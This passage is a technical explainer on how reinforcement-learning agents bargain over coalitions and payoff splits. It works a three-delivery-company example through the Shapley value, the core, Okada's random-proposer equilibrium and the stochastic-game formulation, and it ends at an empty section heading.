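# How reinforcement learners bargain over coalitions without knowing each other's preferences

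## Coalitions, bargaining and learning agents

In coalitional bargaining, parties negotiate which of them will work together and, at the same time, how they will divide the gains. For example, three delivery companies in the same city might each have a depot and a few customers. Their routes overlap, so they would drive less in total if they pooled some deliveries. Each company knows where all the depots and customers are, but not how badly the others want a deal, what they would settle for, or whom they would rather not work with.

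Economists have worked on problems of this kind since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have trained software agents to negotiate through reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. In *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning*, Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to delivery companies, using agents that had "perfect information over states, but not other agents' preferences". The practical motive is to reduce waste. According to British government figures they cite, heavy lorries are filled to 61% of their weight capacity and travel empty for 30% of the distance they drive. Yet few companies share deliveries, partly because dividing the savings fairly is hard.

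### What each coalition can gain

A coalition is a group of agents that agree to act together and share what they gain. The grand coalition contains every agent. In their textbook on the computational side of cooperative game theory, Chalkiadakis, Elkind and Wooldridge describe the field as the study of self-interested agents who can make binding agreements. Because the agreements are binding, once the companies sign, none of them can take the customers and keep the money.

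The basic object of the theory is the characteristic function, v, which gives the total gain each possible coalition can make. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined it as the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He acknowledged that using a single number per coalition assumes the members measure their gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely to one another, which in practice means money. A company that also hates losing a favourite customer to a rival gets less out of a deal than v records, and the rival cannot learn this from v.

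The three-carrier example, which runs through everything that follows, comes from Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*. Each company has three deliveries, each delivery earns 1, and the cost is the distance driven. Working alone, company 1 earns 3, spends 1.42 and keeps 1.58. Company 2 keeps 2.00 and company 3 keeps 2.07, so the three together make 5.65. If they pool everything and drive the best joint routes, they make 6.53. The difference, 0.88, is the gain of the grand coalition, and it comes from cutting the total driving cost by 26%. The same sum for each pair gives the rest of the characteristic function:

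| Coalition | Total gain, v | Equal share per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.293 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Any company alone | 0 | 0 |

This function is superadditive, meaning that v(C ∪ D) is at least v(C) + v(D) whenever C and D have no member in common. Two separate groups therefore never lose by merging, and the total is largest when all three companies cooperate. But all three won't necessarily do so. Under equal sharing, companies 1 and 2 would each get 0.293 in the grand coalition and 0.38 as a pair, so both would prefer to leave company 3 out, even though that lowers the total by 0.12.

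Filling in such a table takes a lot of computation, because every entry requires the best set of routes for that group of companies, and no known method finds such routes quickly in general. With n companies there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 coalitions of two or more members, or four for three companies and 1,013 for ten. Mak and colleagues put the practical limit for methods that need the whole table at about six carriers. Their own agents never received v and had to judge from the map which partnerships looked promising. Not knowing v differs from not knowing another company's preferences, because a company with enough computing time could work out v for itself but could not learn from the map that a competitor urgently needs cash this month.

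### Fair splits and stable splits

A split is the division of a coalition's gain among its members. Two ideas dominate the theory of which splits make sense, and the three-carrier example is small enough that both can be worked out by hand.

The Shapley value pays each agent its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. Imagine the companies entering a room one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the amount by which its arrival raises the total. In the order 1, 2, 3, company 1 arrives to an empty room and adds nothing. Company 2 then brings the total to 0.76, and company 3 lifts it to 0.88, adding 0.12. Three companies can arrive in six orders:

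| Order of joining | Company 1 adds | Company 2 adds | Company 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.74 | 2.05 | 0.49 |
| Average (sum ÷ 6) | 0.457 | 0.342 | 0.082 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 0.88. The general formula takes the same average for any number of agents n: φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)].

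The argument for calling the Shapley value fair is that it is the only way to divide the whole gain that meets three conditions. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) lists them: agents who contribute identically to every coalition get the same payment, an agent who never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's payment for two games played together is the sum of its payments for each.

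Paying the Shapley split would require sizeable transfers. The best joint routes leave company 1 with a single delivery, and its takings after costs fall from 1.58 to 0.88 (the match with the grand coalition's gain is a coincidence). Company 3 does much of the extra driving and collects 3.46. It would have to hand over about 1.31, with 1.16 going to company 1 and 0.15 to company 2.

The core takes a harder-nosed view. It is the set of splits that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three shares. They must add up to 0.88, none may be negative, and every pair must get at least what it could make on its own:

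- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.76
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0.24
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.01

The Shapley value passes the core test, giving the three pairs 0.798, 0.538 and 0.423. The equal split fails the first condition, because companies 1 and 2 together receive 0.587 but could get 0.76 by leaving. Company 3 can get at most 0.12 in any core split, since the other two must receive at least 0.76 of the 0.88. An equal share would give it more than twice that amount.

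The Shapley value does not always lie in the core, so one has to check directly whether it does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard guarantee that it does in convex games, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. The three-carrier game is not convex, because company 2 adds 0.76 when it joins company 1 alone but only 0.64 when it joins companies 1 and 3.

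The core and the Shapley value can divide the same value differently, as in a market for gloves. Two people own a left glove each, a third owns a right glove, and a matched pair is worth 1. The only split in the core gives everything to the owner of the right glove, because the other two will undercut each other down to nothing. The Shapley value gives each left-glove owner one sixth. Garrido-Merchán interprets the gap as the difference between what an agent contributes on average and what it can insist on.

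In other games the core is empty. Bachrach and colleagues describe a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, where any two parties can form a government. The Shapley value gives each party a third of the power, even the one with 2 seats. For a split to be in the core, each of the three pairs would have to hold the entire prize, so their shares would have to add up to three times the prize. But each party belongs to two pairs, so the shares add up to only twice the prize. Some pair can therefore always do better by breaking the agreement.

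The delivery companies do have a nonempty core, but it contains many possible divisions. Company 1's share can be anything from 0.12 to 0.87 without giving any coalition a reason to leave. Which division the companies choose, and whether it is in the core at all, depends on the bargaining rules, specifically who makes the offers and what a company loses by refusing one.

### How one agent learns

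A reinforcement learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It is trained to maximize its total reward over time. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

For the agents of Mak and colleagues, the state contains the locations of all depots and customers, the current bargaining round, and the offers and answers so far. The agent whose turn it is to make an offer, called the proposer, names a coalition and a split. The agents it names, called responders, accept or reject the offer. The reward is zero until a deal closes, when each member receives its share. In these terms, an agent's preferences are its reward function, meaning how much it values each outcome.

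Delay reduces the value of a share through the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A share x agreed in round t is worth γᵗ⁻¹x. Mak and colleagues set γ at 0.99 and ended the bargaining after ten rounds, with every company getting nothing if there was still no deal. Company 1's Shapley share of 0.457 therefore falls to 0.452 if agreement comes in the second round and to 0.417 in the tenth. A low γ describes a company that is impatient or has parcels that must go out the same night.

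Nobody tells the agent what the right offer would have been. In policy-gradient learning, the family of methods most of these systems use, it plays a large batch of negotiations and compares what it earned in each with a baseline, such as its average earnings. It then makes the actions that came before a better-than-usual result more likely and those before a worse one less likely:

change in parameters = learning rate × average of [(return − baseline) × gradient of log π(action | state)]

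Here π is the policy, the return is the discounted reward from the whole negotiation, and the gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. If company 2 has been finishing with 0.30 on average and accepts 0.20 in one negotiation, it has done 0.10 worse than its average, so the update makes it slightly less likely to accept such an offer next time. The method is noisy because an agent can make a sensible offer and still do badly when the other side happens to refuse. It takes many negotiations for such accidents to average out.

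### Why learning beside other learners is harder

Averaging out chance works if the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each outcome. This is true of the road map but not of the other negotiators, whose responses change because they are learning too.

In the simplest approach, independent learning, each agent updates its own policy from its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) show in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the environment non-stationary, meaning that it changes as the other agents learn. For company 1, the chance of moving from one state to the next depends on both the fixed rules of the game and the current policies of companies 2 and 3, so its environment changes every time those companies update their policies.

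Suppose company 1 proposes a pair with company 2, keeps 0.56 and offers 0.20. Early in training, company 2 answers more or less at random and accepts half the time, so the proposal earns company 1 an average of 0.28. Later, company 2 has learned that rejecting low offers earns it more, and it accepts only one such offer in ten. Company 1's average drops to 0.056, although the map and the offer are the same. Company 1 responds by offering more, which in turn teaches company 2 to ask for more. Stored experience becomes outdated in the process because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, it comes from a combination of policies that no longer exists. A learner is therefore right to treat the others as a fixed part of its environment only while their policies stay the same.

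Albrecht and colleagues report that proofs of convergence cover only restricted kinds of game, and that two of the best-known results apply to two agents with two actions each. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a theorem about learners that know their own payoffs and can watch what others do but do not know the others' payoffs. Companies that cannot see each other's preferences are in the same position. As Garrido-Merchán states the result, no smooth learning rule of this kind that reacts only to current play can reach a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that adding some randomness and a memory of two rounds is enough to make play settle in any game that has an equilibrium without randomised choices. Agents with private preferences can therefore still learn to agree, although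 no simple learning rule works in every game.

Training a single controller to act for all three companies would avoid the moving target, but the controller would need one reward to maximise. Albrecht and colleagues note that when agents' interests conflict, there may be no way to combine their rewards that leads to an equilibrium. If the three rewards were added together, the controller would always favour the grand coalition and be indifferent to who gets what, which is what the companies are arguing about. Independent learning at least keeps the companies' interests separate, and Albrecht and colleagues say that it often does about as well as more elaborate methods. Bachrach and colleagues also trained each negotiator on its own reward alone.

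Anyone who wants to hand such negotiations to software must therefore settle three questions. The first is how to model the game so that the public map and the private preferences stay separate. The second is how agents learn whom to approach, what to offer and when to accept. The third is how cooperation fails, and why companies with 0.88 to share sometimes get nothing.

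## Random-proposer bargaining when preferences are known

In the core, company 1 can get anything from 0.12 to 0.87 of the 0.88, so we need bargaining rules to predict the outcome. *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers* (Okada, 1996) supplied the rules that Mak and colleagues later gave to their trained companies. Each of Okada's agents knows the whole characteristic function and knows that the others want as large a share as possible, as early as possible. It can therefore work out what the others will accept before it makes an offer.

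### The rules

Each round has four steps:

1. Chance picks the proposer, with the same probability, 1/n, for each of the n agents.
2. The proposer names a coalition that includes itself and a split of that coalition's gain.
3. The other members of that coalition accept or reject the offer, one after another.
4. If all of them accept, the coalition forms and its members receive their shares. If even one refuses, the offer lapses, a new round begins with a new draw, and the factor γ discounts any later share once more.

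Only the invited agents can accept or reject a proposal, so companies 1 and 2 can sign a deal worth 0.76 without company 3's consent. Bargaining can continue for any number of rounds, and agents who never agree earn nothing. In the 1996 version, agents outside the new coalition keep bargaining among themselves, whereas *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (Okada, 2012) ends the game after one coalition forms. The two versions are equivalent for the three companies because a company left by itself gains nothing.

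Real companies seldom choose at random who makes an offer. Okada (2014), in *Cooperation and Institution in Games*, suggests interpreting an agent's probability of proposing more loosely, as the agent's own estimate of the risk that later negotiations will continue without it.

### What a refusal costs under different rules

Okada's game builds on the two-party model in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), in which the parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Suppose whoever proposes keeps a fraction x. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and keeps x one round later, which is worth γx now. The proposer must therefore offer γx and keeps 1 − γx, so x = 1 − γx and x = 1/(1 + γ). If companies 1 and 2 divided 0.76 this way with γ at 0.95, the first proposer would get 0.390 and the other 0.370. The advantage of going first disappears as γ approaches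 1.

With a third party, the proposer can choose whose consent to seek. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a legislature that divides a budget by majority vote, with a randomly chosen member making each proposal. All n members have the same prospects, so each expects 1/n of the budget from a new round and votes for any proposal that gives it at least γ/n, where γ is the discount factor. The proposer offers γ/n to (n − 1)/2 other members, just enough for a majority, and keeps 1 − γ(n − 1)/(2n). The first proposal passes, and in a legislature of three with γ at 0.95, the proposer takes 0.683, one partner gets 0.317 and the third member gets nothing.

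That result applies to a closed rule, under which members vote on the proposal as it stands. Under an open rule, another member can propose an amendment before the vote. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) reanalysed this case and found that delays tend to be longer, and divisions less equal, than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

*A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) studies the other main model, in which the first agent to reject an offer makes the next one. This rule gives more power to whoever refuses. Both kinds of waste can then occur in equilibrium, since agreement can come late and the coalition can be too small. Under random proposers, refusing is riskier because the agent who refuses may not propose next and may be left out of the next coalition. Responders therefore settle for less, and agreement is no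 longer delayed.

### Deriving the offers

The usual solution is a stationary equilibrium, in which strategies ignore past rounds and no agent gains by deviating alone. Okada also requires this to hold from every point in the negotiation onward, which rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out. Without the restriction to stationary strategies, three or more patient agents could reward and punish one another for past behaviour, and almost any division could be an equilibrium as long as nobody gets less than it could earn alone.

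Let wᵢ be agent i's continuation value, meaning what it expects to earn if the current offer fails and bargaining goes on. Because past rounds do not matter, wᵢ is the same at the start of every round. Refusing is worth γwᵢ today, which gives the acceptance rule:

accept a share x if x ≥ γwᵢ

If company 2 expects 0.371 from a new round and γ is 0.95, it accepts 0.352 and refuses 0.351. Its answer doesn't depend on whether the proposer keeps 0.4 or 0.5.

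A proposer gains nothing by offering more than these thresholds, so it pays each partner exactly γwⱼ and keeps the rest. Its problem is to choose the coalition S, with itself as a member, that leaves the largest remainder:

maximise v(S) − the sum of γwⱼ over the other members j of S

The continuation values depend in turn on these choices. An agent proposes with probability 1/n and collects the largest remainder. Otherwise it collects γwᵢ if the proposer invites it and nothing if the proposer does not. Writing θᵢ for the chance of an invitation when someone else proposes:

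wᵢ = (1/n) × (largest remainder) + (1 − 1/n) × θᵢ × γwᵢ

A set of values and coalition choices that satisfies these conditions for every agent is a stationary equilibrium, and Okada states that at least one always exists.

The same reasoning shows why nobody delays. A proposer who makes an unacceptable offer ends up with γwᵢ. It would earn v(N) − γ(w₁ + … + wₙ) more by proposing the grand coalition, N, offering every other agent its threshold and keeping the rest. Together the agents cannot expect to earn more than v(N), so this gain is at least (1 − γ)v(N), or 0.044 for the three carriers when γ is 0.95. The argument fails in the model of Chatterjee and colleagues because each responder's threshold there reflects what it would earn as the next proposer. Only one of them can be the next proposer, so the thresholds can add up to more than there is to share.

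### When everyone joins on equal terms

Suppose that every proposer invites everyone. The equation for wᵢ is then the same for all agents, so each expects v(N)/n and accepts γv(N)/n. For this to be an equilibrium, no proposer may prefer a smaller coalition S. Moving from S to the grand coalition adds v(N) − v(S) to the total, but the proposer has to pay n − |S| more agents, where |S| is the number of members of S. Inviting everyone is therefore worthwhile if

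v(N) − v(S) ≥ (n − |S|) × γv(N)/n

As γ approaches 1, this becomes the condition in Okada's theorem:

v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/|S| for every coalition S

When agents are patient enough, the grand coalition forms with equal shares, whoever proposes, if and only if no smaller coalition has a higher value per member. This condition is equivalent to the equal split being in the core.

The three-carrier example fails the test because the coalition of all three yields 0.293 per member, while companies 1 and 2 alone would get 0.38 each, but this failure depends on how patient the companies are. Company 3 adds 0.12 to the pair's gain and must be offered γ × 0.293, so companies 1 and 2 include it on equal terms as long as γ is at most 0.409. A company that loses 60% of the gain with every refusal has little bargaining power as a responder and will accept a small share.

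Kawamori (2006), in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, derived the same condition for a family of rules that ranges from random proposers to the rule that the refuser proposes next. When the refuser proposes next, an agent that refuses expects v(N)/(1 + γ(n − 1)) in the following round, so company 3 must be offered more and the limit on γ falls from 0.409 to 0.1875. At a γ of 0.3, for instance, company 3 would accept 0.088 under random proposers but would require 0.165 if refusing let it propose next, which is more than the 0.12 it brings. As γ approaches 1, the difference between the rules vanishes, and both lead to the comparison of values per member.

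### The three carriers

Now suppose γ is 0.95. If companies 1 and 2 always invited company 3, all three would expect 0.293, and company 3 would refuse anything below 0.279. Including it adds only 0.12, so the other two would leave it out. But if they never invited it, company 3 would earn money only when it was randomly chosen as proposer. Its expected payoff would fall to 0.059 and it would accept 0.056, which is less than the 0.12 it adds, so the other two would want to invite it again.

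In equilibrium, companies 1 and 2 invite company 3 just often enough to keep its threshold at 0.12, so company 3's expected payoff is 0.12/0.95 = 0.126. At that threshold, companies 1 and 2 are indifferent between including company 3 and leaving it out.

Companies 1 and 2 belong to every coalition that forms. Their values are equal, and each satisfies 3w = (0.76 − γw) + 2γw, which gives w = 0.76/(3 − γ) = 0.371. Company 3's own equation then gives the rate of invitation, θ₃:

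0.126 = ⅓ × (0.88 − 2 × 0.352) + ⅔ × θ₃ × 0.12

The solution is θ₃ = 0.847. When company 1 or 2 proposes, company 3 gets an invitation about 85% of the time. Since those two propose in two rounds out of three, the overall chance that company 3 ends up outside the deal is ⅔ × 0.153, or about 10%. Only the average rate matters, so company 1 could always invite company 3 as long as company 2 did so less often. If both use the same rate, the possible agreements are:

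| Proposer and coalition | Probability | Company 1 gets | Company 2 gets | Company 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1, all three | 28% | 0.408 | 0.352 | 0.120 |
| Company 1, pair with 2 | 5% | 0.408 | 0.352 | 0 |
| Company 2, all three | 28% | 0.352 | 0.408 | 0.120 |
| Company 2, pair with 1 | 5% | 0.352 | 0.408 | 0 |
| Company 3, all three | 33% | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.176 |

Every deal closes in the first round. The only waste comes from the occasional pair, which forgoes 0.12, so the companies together expect 0.868 instead of 0.88. Greater patience does not steadily reduce this waste, as the same formulas show for other values of γ:

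| γ | Companies 1 and 2 each expect | Company 3 expects | Chance of a deal without company 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.304 | 0.240 | 27% |
| 0.65 | 0.323 | 0.185 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.345 | 0.150 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.126 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.378 | 0.121 | 2% |
| Approaching 1 | 0.380 | 0.120 | approaching 0% |

Exclusion becomes common once γ passes 0.409 and company 3 demands too much for its consent. It becomes rare again as γ approaches 1, because proposing then brings little advantage. Company 3 gets about 0.12 whether it proposes or responds, and even a small risk of exclusion lowers its threshold enough to make it worth including.

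### Why company 1 gets no more than company 2

The limit of (0.38, 0.38, 0.12) can also be justified by Nash's theory of bargaining. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) extends this idea to coalitions by maximising the product over the splits in the core. For the three carriers, the product x₁x₂x₃ would be largest at equal shares, but the core caps company 3 at 0.12. Within the core, the product is largest when company 3 gets 0.12 and the other two divide the remaining 0.76 equally, which is the limit of the bargaining game. Compte and Jehiel proved that the bargaining limit matches the product-maximising split whenever the waste in the bargaining game vanishes as agents become patient.

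This solution differs noticeably from the Shapley value of (0.457, 0.342, 0.082). Company 1 has a higher Shapley value than company 2 because its pair with company 3 is worth 0.24, while company 2's pair with company 3 is worth only 0.01. In the bargaining game, this alternative doesn't help company 1, because it can't credibly threaten to leave company 2 for company 3. It would have to give company 3 half of the 0.24, keeping 0.12, when it can get about 0.38 with company 2.

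Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, treat coalitions' outside options in the same way. Their version of Nash's solution subtracts what each individual can get alone from its payoff before multiplying the payoffs. What a coalition could get by leaving is only a constraint and has no effect unless the proposed split would violate it.

The equal treatment of companies 1 and 2 also depends on their equal chances of proposing. Okada shows that if agent i proposes with probability pᵢ and the grand coalition always forms, the agent expects pᵢv(N). Patient agents will sustain this outcome if those payoffs lie in the core. Suppose company 3 proposed 10% of the time and companies 1 and 2 proposed 45% of the time each. The companies would expect 0.396, 0.396 and 0.088, and companies 1 and 2 would no longer have a reason to leave company 3 out. A mediator could steer patient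 companies to the Shapley split by choosing companies 1, 2 and 3 as proposers about 52%, 39% and 9% of the time.

So the accuracy of the prediction depends on the assumed probability that each player gets to propose, and nobody sets those probabilities in a negotiation by telephone and email. *Coalitional bargaining games* (Gomes, 2022) avoids the problem with a game in which players first choose, simultaneously, the coalition they want to join and then negotiate over the surplus. For majority voting, the solution to this game gives large and small parties more unequal values.

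### When patience does not help

The waste disappears in the limit only because the three-carrier game has a nonempty core. *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* (Okada, 2000) gives an example where the core is empty. Any two of three players can make 0.9, and all three can make 1, but giving every pair at least 0.9 would take a total of 1.35. In equilibrium each proposer picks one partner, keeps 0.6 and offers 0.3, so every player's expected payoff is 0.3 and the grand coalition never forms.

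Player 3 would refuse if player 1 proposed 0.64 for itself, 0.32 for player 2 and 0.04 for player 3, even though this split gives all three more than they get when player 1 pairs with player 2. No coalition has formed yet when player 3 considers the offer, so it still expects about 0.3 from another round.

Okada's remedy is to let players renegotiate a signed deal and keep their existing shares if the new talks fail. The grand coalition then eventually forms, but the outcome is less fair because patient players learn to sign a small deal first and use it to extract more from whoever joins later. If the delivery companies could renegotiate, companies 1 and 2 might sign a deal worth 0.76 and only then approach company 3 about the remaining 0.12.

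### Bargaining with a fixed number of rounds

When everyone knows which round is the last, the game can be solved by backward induction, starting with the final round and working towards the first. Garrido-Merchán points out that game theory and reinforcement learning share this reasoning. Game theorists require a strategy to be optimal from every point onward, which is the same as Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of much of reinforcement learning.

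In the weighted voting game of Bachrach and colleagues, each agent has a weight, a team wins a prize of 1 if its total weight reaches a quota, and a refusal leads to a new, randomly chosen proposer. In their parliament of 49, 49 and 2 seats, without discounting, a refusal in the last round leaves everyone with nothing, so the proposer can keep the whole prize. Each party therefore expects one third before the last proposer is drawn. In the round before, the proposer must give one partner a third and keeps two thirds. If proposers choose their partners evenly, each party again expects one third, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. These expected shares equal the Shapley value however many rounds there are.

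This does not hold for every voting game. Suppose one party has weight 2, two others have weight 1 each, and the quota is 3, so the large party must be in every winning team. With k rounds remaining, each small party expects ⅓ × (5/6)ᵏ⁻¹ and the large party expects the rest:

| Rounds remaining | Large party expects | Each small party expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.278 |
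| 4 | 0.614 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.678 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.065 |

The large party can refuse a proposal without being replaced, since no team can form without it, whereas a small party that refuses may lose its place to the other small party. Each extra round gives the large party another chance to use this advantage. The large party's Shapley value of ⅔ lies between its results for four and five rounds. With many rounds, the outcome approaches the core, where the large party takes everything.

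A deadline also changes the delivery companies' expected payoffs. With the ten rounds and the γ of 0.99 that Mak and colleagues used, backward induction gives 0.398 each for companies 1 and 2 and 0.085 for company 3. Without a deadline, the same γ gives 0.378 each for companies 1 and 2 and 0.121 for company 3. The deadline therefore lowers company 3's expected payoff by about 30%, even though all three companies sign in the first round. A comparison between trained agents and the equilibrium should use the equilibrium of the game the agents played, with or without a deadline.

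### What each company has to know

Okada's solution requires every company to know the gain of every possible coalition, each company's chance of proposing, and everything said in earlier rounds. Each company must also know how much the others value a share of money and how quickly they lose patience, because the thresholds depend on both.

Patience alone can change what a company will accept. Suppose companies 1 and 2 bargain by themselves over 0.76, with equal chances of proposing. If both have a γ of 0.95, each expects 0.38 and accepts any offer of at least 0.361. If company 2's γ is instead 0.90 and both know it, Okada's formula, under which expected payoffs are proportional to pᵢ/(1 − γᵢ), gives company 1 0.507 and company 2 0.253. Company 2 would then accept 0.228. An offer of 0.25 would therefore succeed if company 2's γ is 0.90 but fail if it is 0.95, so company 1 needs to know company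 2's γ to choose its offer.

The companies must also have correct expectations about each other's behaviour. Company 3 insists on 0.12 at a γ of 0.95 because it expects an invitation 85% of the time. If it believed the others would never invite it, it would accept 0.056, even with the same costs, customers and preferences.

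## Writing coalition bargaining as a stochastic game

A learning agent starts without the knowledge that Okada's solution requires, so it must learn which offers succeed by making them. Before it can learn, a programmer must specify what it observes, what it can do, what happens after each action and what reward it receives. The usual framework is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Several agents act in a shared state that changes with their actions, and each receives its own reward.

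### The parts of the game

In *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, Mak and colleagues write the game as a tuple, or ordered list, ⟨N, S, A, T, R, γ⟩. For the delivery companies, its six parts are:

| Part | General meaning | In the delivery negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| N | The agents | Companies 1, 2 and 3 |
| S | The possible states | The delivery map and the current stage of the bargaining |
| A | The joint actions, with one entry per agent | The proposer's offer and each responder's answer |
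| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and joint action | A refusal starts a new round, in which each company has a one-in-three chance of proposing |
| R | Each agent's reward function | Zero until a deal closes, then the agent's share of the coalition's gain |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.95 per round |

Albrecht and colleagues' definition also includes the probability of each starting state. Here, the three depots never move, but each negotiation begins with new customers at random points around them.

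The discount should be applied only once. Mak and colleagues give agent i's reward for a deal as xᵢv(C) in one passage and as γᵗ⁻¹xᵢv(C) in another, where xᵢ is the agent's fraction of the gain v(C). They also discount rewards when adding them up, so a program that used the second formula would discount twice. With γ = 0.95, it would multiply a second-round share by 0.9025 instead of 0.95.

The companies' preferences are part of R, so every company observes the same state but not the others' reward functions. In Mak and colleagues' simulations, however, every company wants the largest discounted share and has the same γ. The companies are not told this, but it holds in every training negotiation, so their policies can adapt to it without receiving it as an input. Mak and colleagues make a similar point about a two-player study by Chang, in which the bargainers' priorities never changed and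 so did not have to be inputs.

Suppose instead that company 3 urgently needed cash in some negotiations but not in others. It would then accept different offers in states that looked identical to company 1. Every agent in a stochastic game observes the full state, so modeling these negotiations would require either making company 3's finances public or using a model with private information.

### What each company observes

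Mak and colleagues represent the state as ⟨D, c, x, r, t, p, a⟩:

- **D, the delivery map**, has a row for each of the three depots and nine customers. Each row gives two coordinates, the owner, and whether the place is a depot. For example, the row for company 2's depot is (0.2, 0.173, 2, 1).
- **c, the proposed coalition**, has a 1 for each member and a 0 for each company left out.
- **x, the proposed split**, gives each company's fraction of the gain.
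- **r, the responses**, has a 1 for each company that has accepted.
- **t** is the current round.
- **p** is the company that proposes in this round.
- **a** shows whether the company whose turn it is must propose or respond.

This comes to 60 numbers. The 48 in the map stay the same throughout a negotiation, and the other 12 change as the companies bargain.

The proposer splits the gain into fractions because it does not know v(C) in advance. A responder must therefore estimate what its fraction is worth. In equilibrium at a γ of 0.95, company 2 would accept 40% of the grand coalition's gain, worth 0.352, but refuse 40% of the gain from a pair with company 1, worth 0.304. Company 2 needs the map and the proposed coalition to tell these offers apart.

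In economic theory, responders need less information because offers are in money. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) defines a stationary voting strategy as a function from an agent's own share to its probability of accepting. That probability cannot depend on the coalition, the proposer, the other shares or any earlier offer.

### One round of the three-carrier example

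Suppose γ is 0.95 and company 1 proposes first. It offers the equilibrium split of the grand coalition's gain, keeping 0.408 and giving 0.352 to company 2 and 0.120 to company 3. As fractions of 0.88, these are 0.464, 0.400 and 0.136. The responders also answer in random order, and here company 3 goes first.

| Moment | c | x | r | t | p | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 begins | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Company 1 proposes |
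| Company 1 has made its offer | 1, 1, 1 | 0.464, 0.400, 0.136 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Company 3 responds |
| Company 3 has accepted | 1, 1, 1 | 0.464, 0.400, 0.136 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | Company 2 responds |
| Company 2 has refused | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | The new proposer proposes |

If company 2 accepts instead, the game ends. The program then finds the best joint routes for the three companies, calculates the gain of 0.88 and pays out the shares. It has to solve this routing problem only for the coalition that forms.

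Agents in a stochastic game normally act simultaneously, but company 2 sees an offer before responding to it. Mak and colleagues therefore update the state after each company's move without advancing the round. Once every company has acted, the program combines their moves into one joint action, such as (offer, refuse, accept).

Another method treats every move as a separate step and gives the waiting companies only one action, "do nothing". Company 3's acceptance then becomes the joint action (do nothing, do nothing, accept). γ must then apply only when a new round begins. A deal among three companies takes one more move than a deal between two, so discounting every move would reduce the grand coalition's gain by an extra 5%, or 0.044, for no economic reason.

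If the companies really moved simultaneously, company 2 would have to answer before seeing the offer. Its only sensible answer would be a rule, such as "accept any share worth at least 0.352".

### When bargaining fits the definition

Cipolina-Kun, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Principles of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Coalitional Bargaining games*, showed that under some assumptions coalitional bargaining games are a subclass of sequential stochastic games, in which agents take turns. The definition of a stochastic game, applied to turn-taking, requires at least the following:

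- Every agent observes the state and all the moves.
- Only one agent has a real choice at each step.
- The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.
- The current state, the action and the next state determine the rewards.

The conditions on the next state and the rewards make up the Markov property, which means that earlier events add no information about what comes next. The offer therefore has to stay in the state while the responders answer. If company 2 responds last, its action is just "accept", and the program could not calculate anyone's reward without the split that company 1 proposed two moves earlier.

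Garrido-Merchán cites proofs by Fink and Takahashi from 1964 that discounted stochastic games have stationary equilibria, but adds that only this guarantee of existence carries over from the simpler cases. Zinkevich and colleagues proved in 2005 that no method can find these equilibria in every game using only the values of the available actions.

With the three carriers, for example, company 1 earns 0.408 at a γ of 0.95 whether it invites company 3 or forms a pair with company 2. The equilibrium requires company 3 to be invited 85% of the time when another company proposes, but that rate cannot be derived from these equal values.

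### When companies cannot repeat a refused proposal

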